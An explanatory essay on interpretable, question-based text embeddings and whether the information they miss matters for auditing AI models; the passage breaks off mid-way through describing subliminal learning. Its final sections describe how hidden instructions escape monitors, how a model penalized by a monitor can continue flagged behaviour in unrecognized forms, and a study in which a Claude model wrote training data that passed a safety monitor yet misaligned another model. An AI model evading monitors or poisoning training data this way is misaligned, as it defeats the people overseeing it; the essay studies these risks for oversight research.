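# Is What Natural-Language Questions Miss Mostly Nuisance, or Does It Matter for Safety?

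## What yes/no questions record about a text, and how the remainder is measured

A text embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text, so that a computer can compare texts or predict something from them. Search engines, clustering tools and many classifiers work this way. In most embeddings, a neural network produces the numbers, and no one can say what any single number means. Researchers have therefore built a readable alternative, in which they ask the same plain-language questions, usually yes/no, about every text and use the answers as the numbers. The readable version usually predicts less accurately than the opaque one. Researchers can interpret this shortfall in different ways, and the interpretation matters for AI safety because AI auditors can now work from plain-language accounts of what a language model computes internally, and they need to know what those accounts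 leave out.

### Two kinds of embedding

An encoder is a function that takes a text of any length and returns a vector of fixed length, z = (z₁, …, z_d), often with several hundred or a thousand entries. Sentence-BERT, E5 and the BGE family are common examples. Developers typically train an encoder on pairs of related texts, adjusting the network until related texts have vectors that are close together and unrelated texts have vectors that are far apart. This training shapes the distances between whole vectors but does not tie any single entry to a named property, so such a vector is called an opaque embedding. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026), a paper on language-model reasoning under a limited token budget, notes that the entries describe a text jointly and that a single entry need not have a direct interpretation.

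A question-based embedding starts instead from a question set, a fixed list of questions asked of every text. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings*, give a toy example with three questions, which ask whether an article is about AI, sports or food. For the sentence "Apple is a technology company", a language model answers yes, no, no, so the embedding is [1, 0, 0]. This vector is easy to read, but it records so little about the sentence that a report on a lawsuit over a chatbot would get the same three numbers.

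An early system called CHiLL applied yes/no questions to clinical notes, but domain experts had to write them. Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*, had a language model write the questions as well as answer them. Most later work starts from their method, QA-Emb. They tested it by predicting people's brain activity from the words of podcast stories. Three people listened to more than 20 hours of these stories while an fMRI scanner recorded responses in roughly 100,000 small regions, or voxels, of each brain. QA-Emb has four steps.

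1. Generate questions. The researchers gave GPT-4 six prompts. Some asked for questions that would help classify sentences from a first-person story, one asked what the neuroscience literature suggests, and another supplied sample sentences from the stories. The result was 674 questions.
2. Answer them. At each word of a story, two small language models (Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3 8B) received the latest ten words and answered every question about them. The researchers averaged the answers.
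3. Prune. Many questions overlap. A regression method called the elastic net penalizes large weights in a way that drives the weights of redundant questions to exactly zero, and a stronger penalty leaves fewer questions. One setting left 29.
4. Fit a linear predictor. Ridge regression picks the weights θ that minimize Σᵢ (yᵢ − θ·v(xᵢ))² + λ‖θ‖², where v(xᵢ) is the vector of answers for passage xᵢ, yᵢ the brain response, and λ a penalty that keeps the weights small. Because blood flow lags behind speech, the regression also receives time-shifted copies of the answers.

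Each weight then measures how much a yes to its question raises or lowers the predicted response at that spot. For instance, the question of whether a sentence describes a physical setting got high weights in regions that neuroscientists already associate with places.

On stories not used for fitting, QA-Emb's predictions had a correlation of 0.116 with the recorded responses, averaged over voxels and the three listeners. That is 26% above Eng1000, an older readable embedding with 985 features based on word co-occurrence, and 5% above BERT, an opaque model from 2018. It is 7% below the best of the LLaMA models, the strongest opaque embeddings in the comparison. For one listener, the 29-question version scored 0.122, compared with 0.118 for all of Eng1000 and about 0.14 for the full question set. Some redundancy remains among the 29 questions, since two of them ask almost the same thing, whether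 the sentence "mentions" or "references" a specific place.

### Better questions, and more of them

QA-Emb gives its question writer sample texts but no contrasting ones, which Sun and colleagues argue yields generic questions. Their own system, CQG-MBQA, has the language model look for differences. They sort 6.8 million texts into 5,000 clusters by content. For each cluster, the model receives 6 texts from inside it, 18 from the nearest neighbouring clusters and 18 from elsewhere, and must write questions whose answer is yes for all of the first group and no for all the others. In their example, whales and dolphins live in water like sharks and are mammals like giraffes, but a question about echolocation distinguishes them from both. A filter then scores each question by its share of yes answers inside the cluster minus its share outside, and drops near-duplicates, which leaves 9,614 questions.

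Sun and colleagues estimate that asking 10,000 questions about each of the 8.8 million passages in a standard search dataset would cost about $245,000, even with a cheap model. To avoid this cost, they train one small classifier per question to predict the language model's answer from AnglE, an opaque embedding of the text. This makes CQG-MBQA a clean case for studying what questions miss, because every answer is a function of the AnglE vector and so cannot contain anything about the text that the vector lacks. Where the answers do worse than AnglE, the vector contained usable information that the answers lost.

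*Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (Oda, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly splits the clusters, from broad to narrow, and generates contrastive questions at each of four levels. Every specific question has a broader parent question that a person can read instead. The table gives the reported scores, out of 100, on three standard tasks. Similarity tests agreement with human ratings of how alike two sentences are, clustering tests how well known topic groups are recovered, and retrieval tests how well relevant passages are ranked for a query.

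| Embedding | Questions | Similarity | Clustering | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA-Emb-style questions | 10,654 | 65.20 | 29.02 | 17.18 |
| CQG-MBQA | 9,614 | 77.60 | 35.48 | 29.97 |
| Hierarchy, level 2 | 861 | 74.28 | 32.61 | 16.71 |
| Hierarchy, level 3 | 3,462 | 78.77 | 36.93 | 27.29 |
| Hierarchy, level 4 | 13,914 | 79.27 | 38.04 | 31.62 |
| AnglE (opaque) | none | 85.93 | 42.11 | 56.19 |

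The choice of questions matters. Contrastive questions score 12.4 points higher on similarity than QA-Emb-style ones, with the same answering method and about a thousand fewer questions. Adding more questions helps less as the set grows. The set quadruples between level 3 and level 4, but similarity rises by only half a point and clustering by about one. Retrieval is the exception, gaining more than four points in that step, though it remains almost 25 points below AnglE. When Oda and colleagues randomly sampled the deeper levels to match the size of the shallower sets, the specific questions did no better than the broad ones and sometimes did worse. The deepest level's gains therefore seem to come from having more questions, not more specific ones.

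### The residual and the residual gap

The residual is the information that an opaque embedding contains and the answers do not. The residual gap is how much worse prediction, or reconstruction of the embedding, becomes without the residual. The same residual can produce different gaps on different tasks. Level 4 of the hierarchy, for example, omits the same information about a text whatever the task, but the omission lowers scores by about 4 points in clustering and 25 in retrieval.

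Subtracting one model's accuracy score from another's can give a misleading measure of what one captures and the other misses. *Fourier power, subjective distance, and object categories all provide plausible models*, a study of visual areas of the brain, explains why. When model A predicts slightly better than model B, the same scores could mean that A accounts for everything B does and a little more, or that the two account for different things, with A somewhat ahead.

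Variance partitioning tells the cases apart by adding a third predictor. Researchers fit one predictor on the answers, one on the embedding, and one on both side by side, then record R² for each, the fraction of the variance in the outcome that the predictions account for on held-out data. Suppose the answers explain 0.48 of the variance, the embedding 0.60, and both together 0.62. Then:

- unique to the embedding: R²(both) − R²(answers) = 0.62 − 0.48 = 0.14
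- unique to the answers: R²(both) − R²(embedding) = 0.62 − 0.60 = 0.02
- shared: R²(answers) + R²(embedding) − R²(both) = 0.48 + 0.60 − 0.62 = 0.46

The residual gap is 0.14. The plain difference, 0.60 − 0.48 = 0.12, understates it by subtracting the 0.02 that only the answers explain. In general, the plain difference equals the embedding's unique part minus the answers' unique part, and the error can be large. If the answers and the embedding each explained 0.55 and together explained 0.70, the plain difference would be zero even though the answers missed 0.15.

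The same subtraction extends to any number of feature sets. *Stacked regressions and structured variance partitioning for interpretable brain maps* defines the unique part of one set as the score of all the sets together minus the score of all the others together. Noise in held-out data can push this value below zero. Shimizu, Antonello and colleagues (2026), who apply the method to brain recordings in *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance*, set such values to zero. A mismatch in inputs also counts as unique variance. If the embedding covers five hundred words of context and the answers cover only ten, part of the gap comes from the missing words rather than the questions. Kolling and Toneva (2026) raise this possibility about their own comparison in *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations*.

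QA-Emb's 7% deficit against LLaMA is a simple difference between correlations. Benara and colleagues compared the two scores without a joint predictor, so the figure does not measure how much LLaMA captured that the 674 questions missed. The true gap could well be bigger.

### Where a gap comes from

A gap can have four causes: nobody asked the relevant question, the model answered incorrectly, a yes or no was too coarse, or no question captures the content.

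Unasked questions account for a good deal of the early shortfall. Replacing QA-Emb's questions while keeping the answering method the same raised the similarity score from 65.20 to 77.60, so at least 12.40 points of its deficit on that task came from the choice of questions. Any fixed list carries this risk. In *SCRIBE*, Kolling, Moussa and colleagues (2026) describe words along 65 properties taken from neuroscience and concede that a predefined set may miss aspects of meaning.

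Wrong answers are common enough to matter. Benara and colleagues checked their language models on 54 datasets with known labels and found good accuracy on average, but near-chance performance on the seemingly easy question of whether a text is about math research. The texts for which the correct answer was no came from neighbouring fields such as chemistry and were full of numbers and notation, and the models answered yes for most of them. In CQG-MBQA, the small classifiers reproduce the language model's answers 96% of the time, but 88% of those answers are no, so a classifier that always answered no would score 88%. In about a quarter of the cases where the classifiers answer yes, the language model had answered no.

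Such errors affect predictions much less than they affect a reader who looks up one answer about one text. Benara and colleagues trained a single fast model to imitate all 674 answers. It agreed with the original yes/no answers only 88.5% of the time, yet the correlation with brain responses fell only from 0.114 to 0.111, because every prediction pools many questions and the mistakes partly cancel.

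Yes/no questions miss some information because their answers are coarse. A yes covers both a slightly sceptical sentence and a scathing one. When Benara and colleagues let the fast model report its probability of a yes instead of a hard 1 or 0, the correlation rose from 0.111 to 0.113, so rounding had lost a little information. Kolling and colleagues avoid the problem by having language models rate each property from 0 to 6. Forcing a yes or no can also bias the answers in one direction. *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models' rate of support for value statements fell from 74.5% on a continuous scale to 60.7% in a yes/no format.

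The remainder may also include content that no question could capture, such as the exact wording of a passage or an unnamed statistical pattern spread thinly over many words. The retrieval scores hint at this. BM25, a decades-old search formula that matches the literal words of a query against those of a passage, scores 43.23 on the retrieval tasks in the table, compared with 31.62 for nearly 14,000 questions. Particular words evidently carry information that questions about topic and purpose discard. But a questioner could ask about every word in the dictionary, so the BM25 result may only reflect more questions nobody asked. It is hard to distinguish unasked questions from content that no question could capture, but the distinction matters because a longer list of questions would help only with the unasked ones.

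### Activations, probes and oversight

The reasoning so far about texts also applies to the inside of a language model. The model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector that it revises layer by layer. The vector for a given token at a given layer is called an activation. Like an opaque embedding, an activation is a long row of numbers without stated meanings. The LLaMA embeddings in QA-Emb's comparison were activations from chosen layers of the model.

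The standard tool for reading an activation is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on activations to detect one property, such as whether a word is a noun. Researchers commonly trained one probe on the activation and another on a simple baseline, such as a fixed vector for the word regardless of context, and reported the difference in scores. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) identifies the same flaw in this practice that plain subtraction has elsewhere. Suppose an activation encodes part of speech only for ambiguous words, where the word alone doesn't determine it. Because ambiguous words are fairly rare, the activation's probe scores below the baseline's, and the difference is negative even though the activation holds exactly the information the baseline lacks.

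To correct for this, they train one probe on the baseline and the activation together and another on the baseline alone, then subtract the second probe's score from the first's. For the second layer of ELMo, an early language model, the plain difference gave 0.16 bits of part-of-speech information beyond the baseline, while this conditional method gave 0.20. In RoBERTa, a later model with twelve layers, the plain difference suggested that such information decays in the upper layers. Most of that decay turned out to be in information the baseline already supplied, while the part that depends on context persisted much deeper into the network. When the answers to a question set serve as the baseline, the same subtraction gives the residual gap for an activation.

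Hewitt and colleagues count only usable information, meaning what a chosen family of predictors can extract. An encrypted document holds as much information about its topic, in Shannon's mathematical sense, as the decrypted one, but no simple classifier can extract it. Answers can therefore have a unique share even when a program computes them from the embedding itself, as in CQG-MBQA, because the computation can make information usable that a linear predictor could not extract from the embedding. If a linear predictor gains nothing from adding the activation to the answers, then the answers missed nothing that a linear predictor can use, but a more powerful predictor might still find something in the activation.

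In oversight, an auditor (a person or AI agent) investigates a model for undesired behaviour or hidden aims. The auditor cannot interpret a raw activation, so they rely on answers to questions about it or on a description written by a second model. A natural language autoencoder produces such a description and also tries to rebuild the activation from it. The audited model's later layers, however, compute with the whole activation, including the residual. Even a feature with a clear name can pass along information that the name does not mention, a problem known as leakage. The residual can therefore influence what the model does without the auditor seeing it, and there are two views of how worrying this is.

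One view holds that the residual is mostly noise and nuisance, information that helps predict the labels of one dataset, often because of how that dataset was collected or labelled, but has no bearing on the question of interest. If so, an auditor loses little by ignoring it, and may even do better without it, since a predictor that uses only readable answers can fit fewer quirks of the data.

The other view is that the residual can contain what an auditor is looking for, such as a hidden encoding, a cue of manipulation or a memorized identifier. Such content may appear in one text out of thousands and barely change an average score, so a small residual gap is not a reason to stop looking.

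## The case that what questions miss is mostly nuisance

A trained encoder keeps whatever helps it tell related texts from unrelated ones, including traces of how the texts were collected. A question set contains only properties that a person can put into words and defend. A political scientist who wants to know what senators argue about would not ask whether each text came from Twitter, but an opaque embedding usually records this anyway. Suppose a predictor does better with the embedding than with the answers to the questions, partly because tweets and bill summaries happen to have different labels in one dataset. Losing that part of the accuracy does no harm, because it would not have carried over to other data. The strongest version of the nuisance view is that part of the residual gap is a benefit of using questions.

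People who build language datasets ran into this problem long before question-based embeddings existed. In natural language inference, a system decides whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for the main datasets. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It still chose the right label for about 67% of examples in one dataset and 53% in another, when guessing would be right about a third of the time. Workers who had to write a contradiction often used a negation such as "nobody", and the classifier had learned to associate such words with contradiction. More sophisticated systems also did much worse on the examples that this classifier got wrong, so some of their apparent skill at inference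 came from similar patterns in how the workers wrote.

### Source and language in text embeddings

Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, measured how much such traces distort comparisons between texts. A standard clustering algorithm run on a mix of senators' tweets and congressional bill summaries produces some clusters that are mostly tweets and others that are mostly bill summaries, whatever the topic. Training may be part of the cause. Developers often draw each batch of training pairs from a single source, so the network rarely has to compare texts across sources, and texts from each source can end up in a separate region of the embedding space.

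Fan and colleagues model an embedding as a sum:

x = B_z z + B_c c + B_u u + ε

Here z is the content of interest, c is a known confounder such as source or language, u is any unknown confounders, and ε is noise. The B matrices determine how each part enters the vector. A search tool compares two texts by the dot product of their vectors, x₀·x₁. This expands into a term for shared content, (B_z z₀)·(B_z z₁), a term for shared source, (B_c c₀)·(B_c c₁), and several cross terms. Two tweets on different topics can therefore be closer together than a tweet and a bill on the same topic.

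They remove the confounder with LEACE, a method from 2023. It finds the matrix P that changes the vectors as little as possible, minimizing the average of ‖Px − x‖², subject to Px having zero covariance with c. After this, no linear classifier can identify the source better than by always guessing the most common source.

Fan and colleagues tested erasure on ten embedding models. They pooled newspaper articles, bill summaries and executive orders, then clustered them. For every model, the clusters matched 21 policy topics better after erasure. For one small model, GIST-small, purity (how far each cluster holds a single topic) rose from 0.330 to 0.483. The gains in search were larger. Using summaries of Swiss court decisions in German, French and Italian, they tested whether a summary's nearest neighbour was its own counterpart in another language. For German and Italian, the model E5-large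 succeeded 17.5% of the time before erasure and 82.6% after it. To check whether erasers also remove useful content, they applied erasers fitted on one collection to unrelated benchmarks for legal search, news search and sentence similarity. Scores there did not fall.

Removing information clearly improved these embeddings, and a question set about court rulings would have left out the language of the text anyway. But clustering and similarity search use no labels, so language influences their results as strongly as the embedding encodes it, whereas a predictor trained on labels can learn to ignore it. The experiments show that opaque embeddings contain a lot of nuisance, but they do not measure how much of the gap between embeddings and answers comes from it. In the benchmarks described earlier, the opaque embedding AnglE beat every question set at clustering, even with none of its nuisance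 removed.

LEACE also requires someone to know the confounder and label it. It did not help with English news articles from dozens of outlets, many of which contributed only a handful of texts. In *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (2026) tested methods that need no labels. One of their methods clusters the embeddings and erases cluster membership as if it were the source. On Swiss rulings in three languages, it matched the labelled version, ranking the right counterpart in the top ten results 96.9% of the time.

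The method worked less cleanly on US Supreme Court summaries from three publishers. A linear probe still recovered the publisher with a score of 0.699, compared with 0.615 after labelled erasure (0.5 is chance). Search was nearly as good as after labelled erasure, however, scoring 0.787 against 0.800. Kiepura and colleagues also found cases in which linear probes fell almost to chance while nonlinear ones still recovered the confounder well. An embedding can therefore work much better for its purpose while still containing a lot of the unwanted information.

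### What simple features explain in brain recordings

The most striking numbers for the nuisance view come from attempts to predict brain activity. An influential 2021 study compared 43 language models by how well their activations predicted people's brain responses to text. In one of its three datasets, the best model, GPT2-XL, accounted for all the variance that could be explained given the noise in the data. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed the same three datasets to find out what those activations were predicting.

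The main dataset contains two experiments. In the first, nine people read 96 passages of four sentences each, and in the second, six people read 72 passages of three or four sentences. An fMRI scanner took one image after each sentence. Earlier researchers had shuffled the sentences before dividing them into training and test data, so the training data often included neighbours of a test sentence from the same passage. Since fMRI signals change slowly, neighbouring scans resemble each other whatever the person is reading.

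To test how well that resemblance alone could predict brain responses, Feghhi and colleagues built features that contain no words. Each sentence gets a row of zeros with a single 1 marking its place in the experiment, and a blur then spreads that mark onto nearby sentences in the same passage. These features encode only which scans lie close together in time, yet they predicted brain responses better than GPT2-XL. They covered 81.5% of what GPT2-XL explained in the first experiment and 62.7% in the second. This share is calculated by dividing what GPT2-XL adds to the simple features by what it explains alone, then subtracting the result from one.

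Putting all of a passage's sentences in either the training data or the test data removes this shortcut. It also changed which layers of GPT2-XL predicted best, from the early and late layers with shuffled sentences to the middle layers with whole passages. The table shows the share of GPT2-XL's success that simple features accounted for when passages were kept whole.

| Features | First experiment | Second experiment |
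|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| plus a fixed vector for each word | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| plus word senses | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| plus sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

GPT2-XL with random weights, which has learned nothing about language, also predicted brain responses. Some had taken this as a sign that the model's architecture resembles the brain. Sentence length and position accounted for 98.4% and 100% of that success. In a second dataset, recorded with electrodes while people read isolated sentences, a word's position in its sentence accounted for 81.6% of what the trained GPT2-XL explained. In the third dataset, GPT2-XL did no better than chance when the stories were kept whole.

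These results show that the original scores shouldn't be taken at face value, but they support the nuisance view less than they first seem to. Length and position are plausible nuisance for a researcher interested in meaning, but the fixed word vectors, which supply much of the 81.2% and 90.1%, carry what words mean. A question set could ask about word meanings, so their importance does not show that what questions miss is worthless. Feghhi and colleagues also warn that complex features may have a much larger advantage in datasets with many hours of recordings per person.

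Antonello raises a related worry in *Language Models* about what successful predictions mean. Some recordings seem to contain traces of words the listener has not yet heard, but he argues that these traces may reflect the statistics of language rather than prediction by the brain.

### Thirty-five questions against a language model

Antonello also co-authored the best evidence that a few questions can be enough. The question-based method of Benara and colleagues had trailed the best LLaMA embedding by 7%. In *Evaluating scientific theories as predictive models in language neuroscience*, Singh, Antonello and colleagues (2025) started with 606 questions, each representing a theory about what some part of the brain responds to. They wrote many by hand and generated the rest with GPT-4. Language models again answered the questions about ten-word stretches of spoken stories, and a selection procedure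 kept 35 questions that predicted brain responses well without duplicating one another. Most of the 35 concern touch, space, numbers, planning, communication or beliefs.

On held-out data, predictions from the 35 questions had a correlation of 0.097 with brain responses, 13.9% higher than those from Eng1000, the older readable embedding. Across eight listeners, five of whom had played no part in the choice of questions, the questions beat LLaMA by 12.0% on average. With only five stories of training data (about 75 minutes), they beat the best alternative by 43.4%. This pattern is what we would expect if the questions mostly miss nuisance, since fitting quirks does the most harm when data are scarce.

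Singh and colleagues also tested whether the weight on each question reflected the brain's response to that question's subject. They created new stories in which each paragraph emphasised the subject of one question, and measured one listener's responses. For 33 of the 35 questions, the pattern of responses across the brain correlated positively with the original weights. The average correlation was only 0.16, but it rose to 0.43 in the 1% of voxels that the questions predicted best. This suggests that the weights were not just artifacts of the original stories.

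In *Open reviews* (2026), a reviewer of the study accepts that the questions perform about as well as LLaMA but doubts that they do better. LLaMA received only ten words of context, which matches what the questions covered but removes one of a language model's main strengths. The team also compressed each listener's roughly 100,000 voxels into 100 components before fitting, which could favour a small set of features. LLaMA did clearly better for one of the three original listeners, and for another the questions' lead disappeared when the analysis covered all voxels.

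The 43.4% figure also needs careful interpretation. The reviewer estimates from the chart that the correlation rose from about 0.015 to about 0.025. The 35 questions also appear to have been selected using the full training data, so the test with five stories drew on more than five stories.

The same reviewer proposes a useful control: cutting LLaMA down to 35 dimensions with the same kind of selection and rerunning the comparison. If the shortened LLaMA did equally well with little data, the advantage would come from having few features, whether or not anyone could read them. The reviewer also asks for a joint fit of questions and LLaMA, which would measure the residual gap directly.

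Kolling and colleagues later compared the same 35 questions with a language model and got the opposite result. They used recordings of seven people listening to autobiographical stories and added 65 rated properties of their own. Their scores are correlations corrected for noise in the recordings.

| Features | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama-2, before it processes context | 0.119 |
| 35 questions | 0.178 |
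| 65 rated properties | 0.184 |
| 35 questions and 65 properties together | 0.202 |
| Llama-2, with context | 0.239 |

The questions score about a quarter lower than Llama-2 here, whereas Singh and colleagues found that they scored about an eighth higher. Scarce data cannot easily explain the reversal, because Kolling and colleagues trained on nine stories, close to the five-story setting in which the questions had their largest lead. Context is a more likely explanation, since Llama-2's score doubles when it processes the surrounding words, and a ten-word limit could have lowered LLaMA's score in the earlier study. But the two studies also used different versions of the model, different sets of voxels and different fitting procedures, so the cause remains uncertain.

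Closeness in time cannot explain Llama-2's lead, because Kolling and colleagues tested on a whole story that the training data did not include. They examined grammar as a possible source, using parts of speech, the distance between grammatically linked words and the depth of each sentence's structure. In a frontal region that neuroscientists often associate with grammar, Llama-2 shared significantly more of its predictive power with these features than the 65 properties did. Kolling and colleagues acknowledge that this overlap does not establish how much of the lead comes from grammar. Grammar is a nuisance in a study of word meaning, but researchers studying how the brain handles language would want to keep it.

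The 35 questions also missed things that people can easily state. Adding the 65 named properties, which include temperature, pain and fear, raised the score from 0.178 to 0.202, about 40% of the way to Llama-2's score.

### Named features can be spurious too

The nuisance view assumes that a question set keeps artifacts out because a person has to state and defend each question. Image classifiers called concept bottleneck models provide a test of that assumption. These models first score a picture on concepts that people can interpret, then use a simple final layer to predict the label from those scores alone.

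*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) examined models trained on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the background is a misleading clue to the type of bird. In one model, the leading concepts for "waterbird" included beach, harbor and lake, which are all easy to understand but are artifacts of the dataset.

Six people reviewed the model's concepts and removed those that seemed spurious. The model's accuracy on its worst group, such as waterbirds photographed on land, then fell from 25.8% to 13.9% on average, with large differences between sessions. With only 10 to 30 concepts, the model had probably relied so heavily on backgrounds that it made little use of the birds themselves. Retraining on the same pictures raised the figure to 33.2%, but the model learned new background concepts, including water and bamboo. In a second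 type of model, with 100 to 200 concepts based on image patches, removal alone raised worst-group accuracy slightly, from 71.9% to 74.4%.

Readable descriptions of text have a similar weakness. In two brain regions linked to meaning, the 35 questions shared more of their predictive power with grammar than the 65 properties did, even though most of the questions are about meaning. For example, a "yes" to a question about an action may partly indicate that the passage contains a verb.

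*AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) explains how a readable model can inherit a shortcut. The method starts with an opaque classifier, the teacher, and a large pool of unnamed features extracted from an embedding. In each round it adds the feature that best accounts for the remaining disagreement with the teacher, and it names the chosen features at the end. On a news-topic dataset, about 94 features came within 0.2 percentage points of the teacher's accuracy, while a simple classifier on the full pool used more than 31,000. But features are chosen because they help match the teacher, so if the teacher relies on a shortcut, the readable copy will too. The 35 brain questions were also selected because they predicted well, and predictive accuracy alone doesn't show whether they did so for good reasons.

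A defender of the nuisance view can reply that names let people find artifacts, even if they don't keep them out. Stammer and colleagues expect shortcuts to be easier to spot in a small set of names, because a person can check a few dozen but not thousands. The Waterbirds experiments partly support this. People who saw the names could pick out the backgrounds, and their choices led to a better repair than ordinary retraining. Enouen and Galhotra used each picture's scores on the concepts people had rejected as labels. They gave more weight to pictures in which bird and background broke the usual pattern, and blended images of the rejected concepts into other images, which raised worst-group accuracy to 51.9%.

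This reply is good when the shortcut has its own name, but weaker when the shortcut is hidden in a concept that looks harmless. For example, a reviewer would have no reason to reject a concept about beaks that also responds to water.

### When the artifact is the finding

Someone studying a set of documents can treat an artifact as a distraction, but an auditor studying a deployed system may need to report it. For example, E5-small, a smaller relative of the model in the Swiss experiment, placed the matching document first in only 2.7% of searches between German and Italian before erasure. Language is nuisance to a scholar comparing rulings, but if a lawyer using a search tool built on this model can't find the Italian version of a ruling, an audit ought to catch the tool's bias toward one language.

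A text's source can matter in the same way. Kiepura and colleagues cite evidence that neural search systems favour text written by language models over comparable human writing, so information about a text's origin affects what people read. Writing style is only a nuisance when someone is sorting documents by topic, but it can help identify who wrote them.

The defender answers by distinguishing the auditor's predictor from the system under audit. If only the predictor uses an artifact, such as closeness in time between brain scans, the artifact reveals nothing about the system and the auditor should remove it. If the system itself uses the artifact, the auditor should add a question about it, such as whether a result is in the same language as the query. That moves the information from the residual into the question set.

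This works for artifacts the auditor already suspects. Fan and colleagues say their method cannot directly handle unlabeled patterns, such as an unreported change in how a corpus was collected over many years. An auditor who has dismissed the residual as nuisance is unlikely to look for such a pattern.

### What would show that a residual is nuisance

Experiments can test whether a residual is nuisance. If it is, it should lose its predictive value under distribution shift, and removing it should not change any behaviour of interest.

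For the first part, a researcher fits one predictor on the answers and another on the answers plus the embedding, then applies both, unchanged, to data collected in a different way. In the earlier invented example, the two predictors explained 0.48 and 0.62 of the variance, a gap of 0.14. If they explain 0.45 and 0.44 in the new data, the gap has disappeared, and the embedding's extra information was useful only in the first dataset. If they explain 0.45 and 0.58, most of the gap remains, and the embedding probably contains something more general that the questions missed.

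The new data must not share the suspected artifact. In the brain studies, the predictor had not seen the shuffled test sentences, but it had trained on neighbouring ones, and the problem appeared only when whole passages were kept together. Even an unseen story may not be different enough, because Feghhi and colleagues mention that fMRI signals drift upward at the start of a story. An embedding that encodes position could therefore predict the drift in every story without capturing anything about language. And if the gap disappears on new data, the residual may still matter, because the new data may lack the cases in which it did.

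For the second part, the researcher removes the information and looks for changes. Fan and colleagues come closest to a full example for text embeddings. Erasing information about source or language improved results on the tasks they cared about and left results on unrelated benchmarks intact, though they tested only confounders they had already identified. To test a language model, a researcher could rebuild an activation from the answers alone, substitute it for the original, and run the later layers. If the model then answers and refuses the same requests as before, it did not need the residual for those behaviours.

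Such a test can go wrong in several ways. Linear erasure may leave information that a nonlinear probe can recover. The later layers of a language model are also nonlinear, so unchanged behaviour might only mean that the information was still there. Erasure can also remove too much. When content and confounder are related, as when one court publishes mostly in one language, LEACE alters some of the content too, and that may be what changes the behaviour. Finally, the researcher can only compare behaviours that someone thought to measure. This is a serious limit in cases like subliminal learning, where a model passes on a trait through data that seem unrelated to it.

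The brain studies cannot supply this second part, because they measure how well features predict a brain's responses, and no one can delete a feature from the brain to see what changes.

An auditor needs both parts because their results can differ. In Waterbirds, a beach reveals little about a bird's type once the usual backgrounds change, so the shift test would mark it as an artifact. Yet removing such concepts from the model cut its accuracy on the worst group by almost half. An auditor who ignored the background would have missed how the model was making its decisions.

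## The case that what questions miss can matter for safety

Some people think the residual matters for safety because tests on available data can miss rare or deliberately hidden content. These tests can become even less informative when developers remove the harmful content their questions catch, because the harmful content that remains is what the questions miss.

### The arithmetic of a rare feature

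Suppose that one text in 10,000 contains a hidden instruction, and that the instruction shifts the text's embedding by one unit in a direction that nothing else affects. If p is the share of texts with the feature and s is the size of the shift, the feature adds this much to the variance of the embeddings:

p(1 − p)s² = 0.0001 × 0.9999 × 1² ≈ 0.0001

If the variances of all the entries sum to 1, a description that captures everything except the hidden instruction explains 99.99% of the total. The same would be true if the description instead missed only a memorized phone number or a manipulative phrase that was equally rare.

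Yet a probe that measured the right direction in the embedding would easily detect the instruction. With a total variance of 1, a typical text lies about one unit from the average text, so the instruction moves an embedding about as far as all the text's other properties combined. If the embedding has 1,000 entries and the variance is spread evenly, the standard deviation in any one direction is about 0.03, so the instruction would stand out by more than 30 standard deviations. It has almost no effect on the overall score only because just one of the 10,000 texts contains it.

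Accuracy scores have the same weakness. A predictor that is wrong on every text that contains the instruction loses only 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. Reading a random sample doesn't help much either. An auditor who reads 1,000 texts has a 90% chance of seeing none with the instruction, and would need to read about 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

A feature can also add little variance because it is faint. If half of all texts have a feature that shifts their embeddings by 0.02 units, the feature adds 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.02² = 0.0001 to the variance, as much as the rare instruction does. Every sample of texts would include some with the feature, but none would look unusual on its own.

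None of this shows that the missing 0.01% contains anything harmful. Most rare features of text are probably typos, broken formatting and odd names, as the nuisance view would predict. An auditor needs further reason to think harmful content is concentrated there.

### What remains after checking

Suppose a developer uses a set of questions to filter a million training texts, 1,000 of which are harmful. The questions catch 95% of the harmful texts, and the developer deletes those 950. The 95% figure was correct for the original data, but it doesn't apply to the filtered data. A second pass with the same questions would miss all 50 remaining harmful texts and find nothing wrong.

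Nobody in this example is trying to evade the filter. If a developer penalizes a model whenever a monitor flags its output, the model can avoid the penalty by giving up the flagged behaviour or by continuing it in a form the monitor doesn't recognize. The penalty alone does not favour giving it up. An attacker who can test texts against the monitor can search for such forms deliberately. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that a Claude model could write training data that passed a safety monitor and still made a small research model misaligned.

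Judging texts one at a time can also miss harm that depends on the rest of the dataset. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that the same training examples can have little effect in one dataset and do harm in another.

A weakness in the evidence for the nuisance view is that senators' tweets, Swiss court rulings and brain recordings all come from settings where nobody was trying to hide anything from the researcher. An artifact like the closeness in time between two brain scans doesn't change when someone checks for it.

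### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

The best-known example of harmful content with no readable sign comes from model distillation, in which developers train a student model to imitate a teacher model's outputs. Developers often filter those outputs first to keep the teacher's flaws out of the student. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that traits can pass to the student despite this filtering. Their main experiment had four steps.

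1. Make a teacher. The researchers took an existing model and gave it a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before every conversation, saying that it loved owls.
2. Generate data. The teacher continued lists of numbers, with replies such as "285, 574, 384".
3. Filter. The researchers discarded every reply that broke a strict format, so that only numbers remained.
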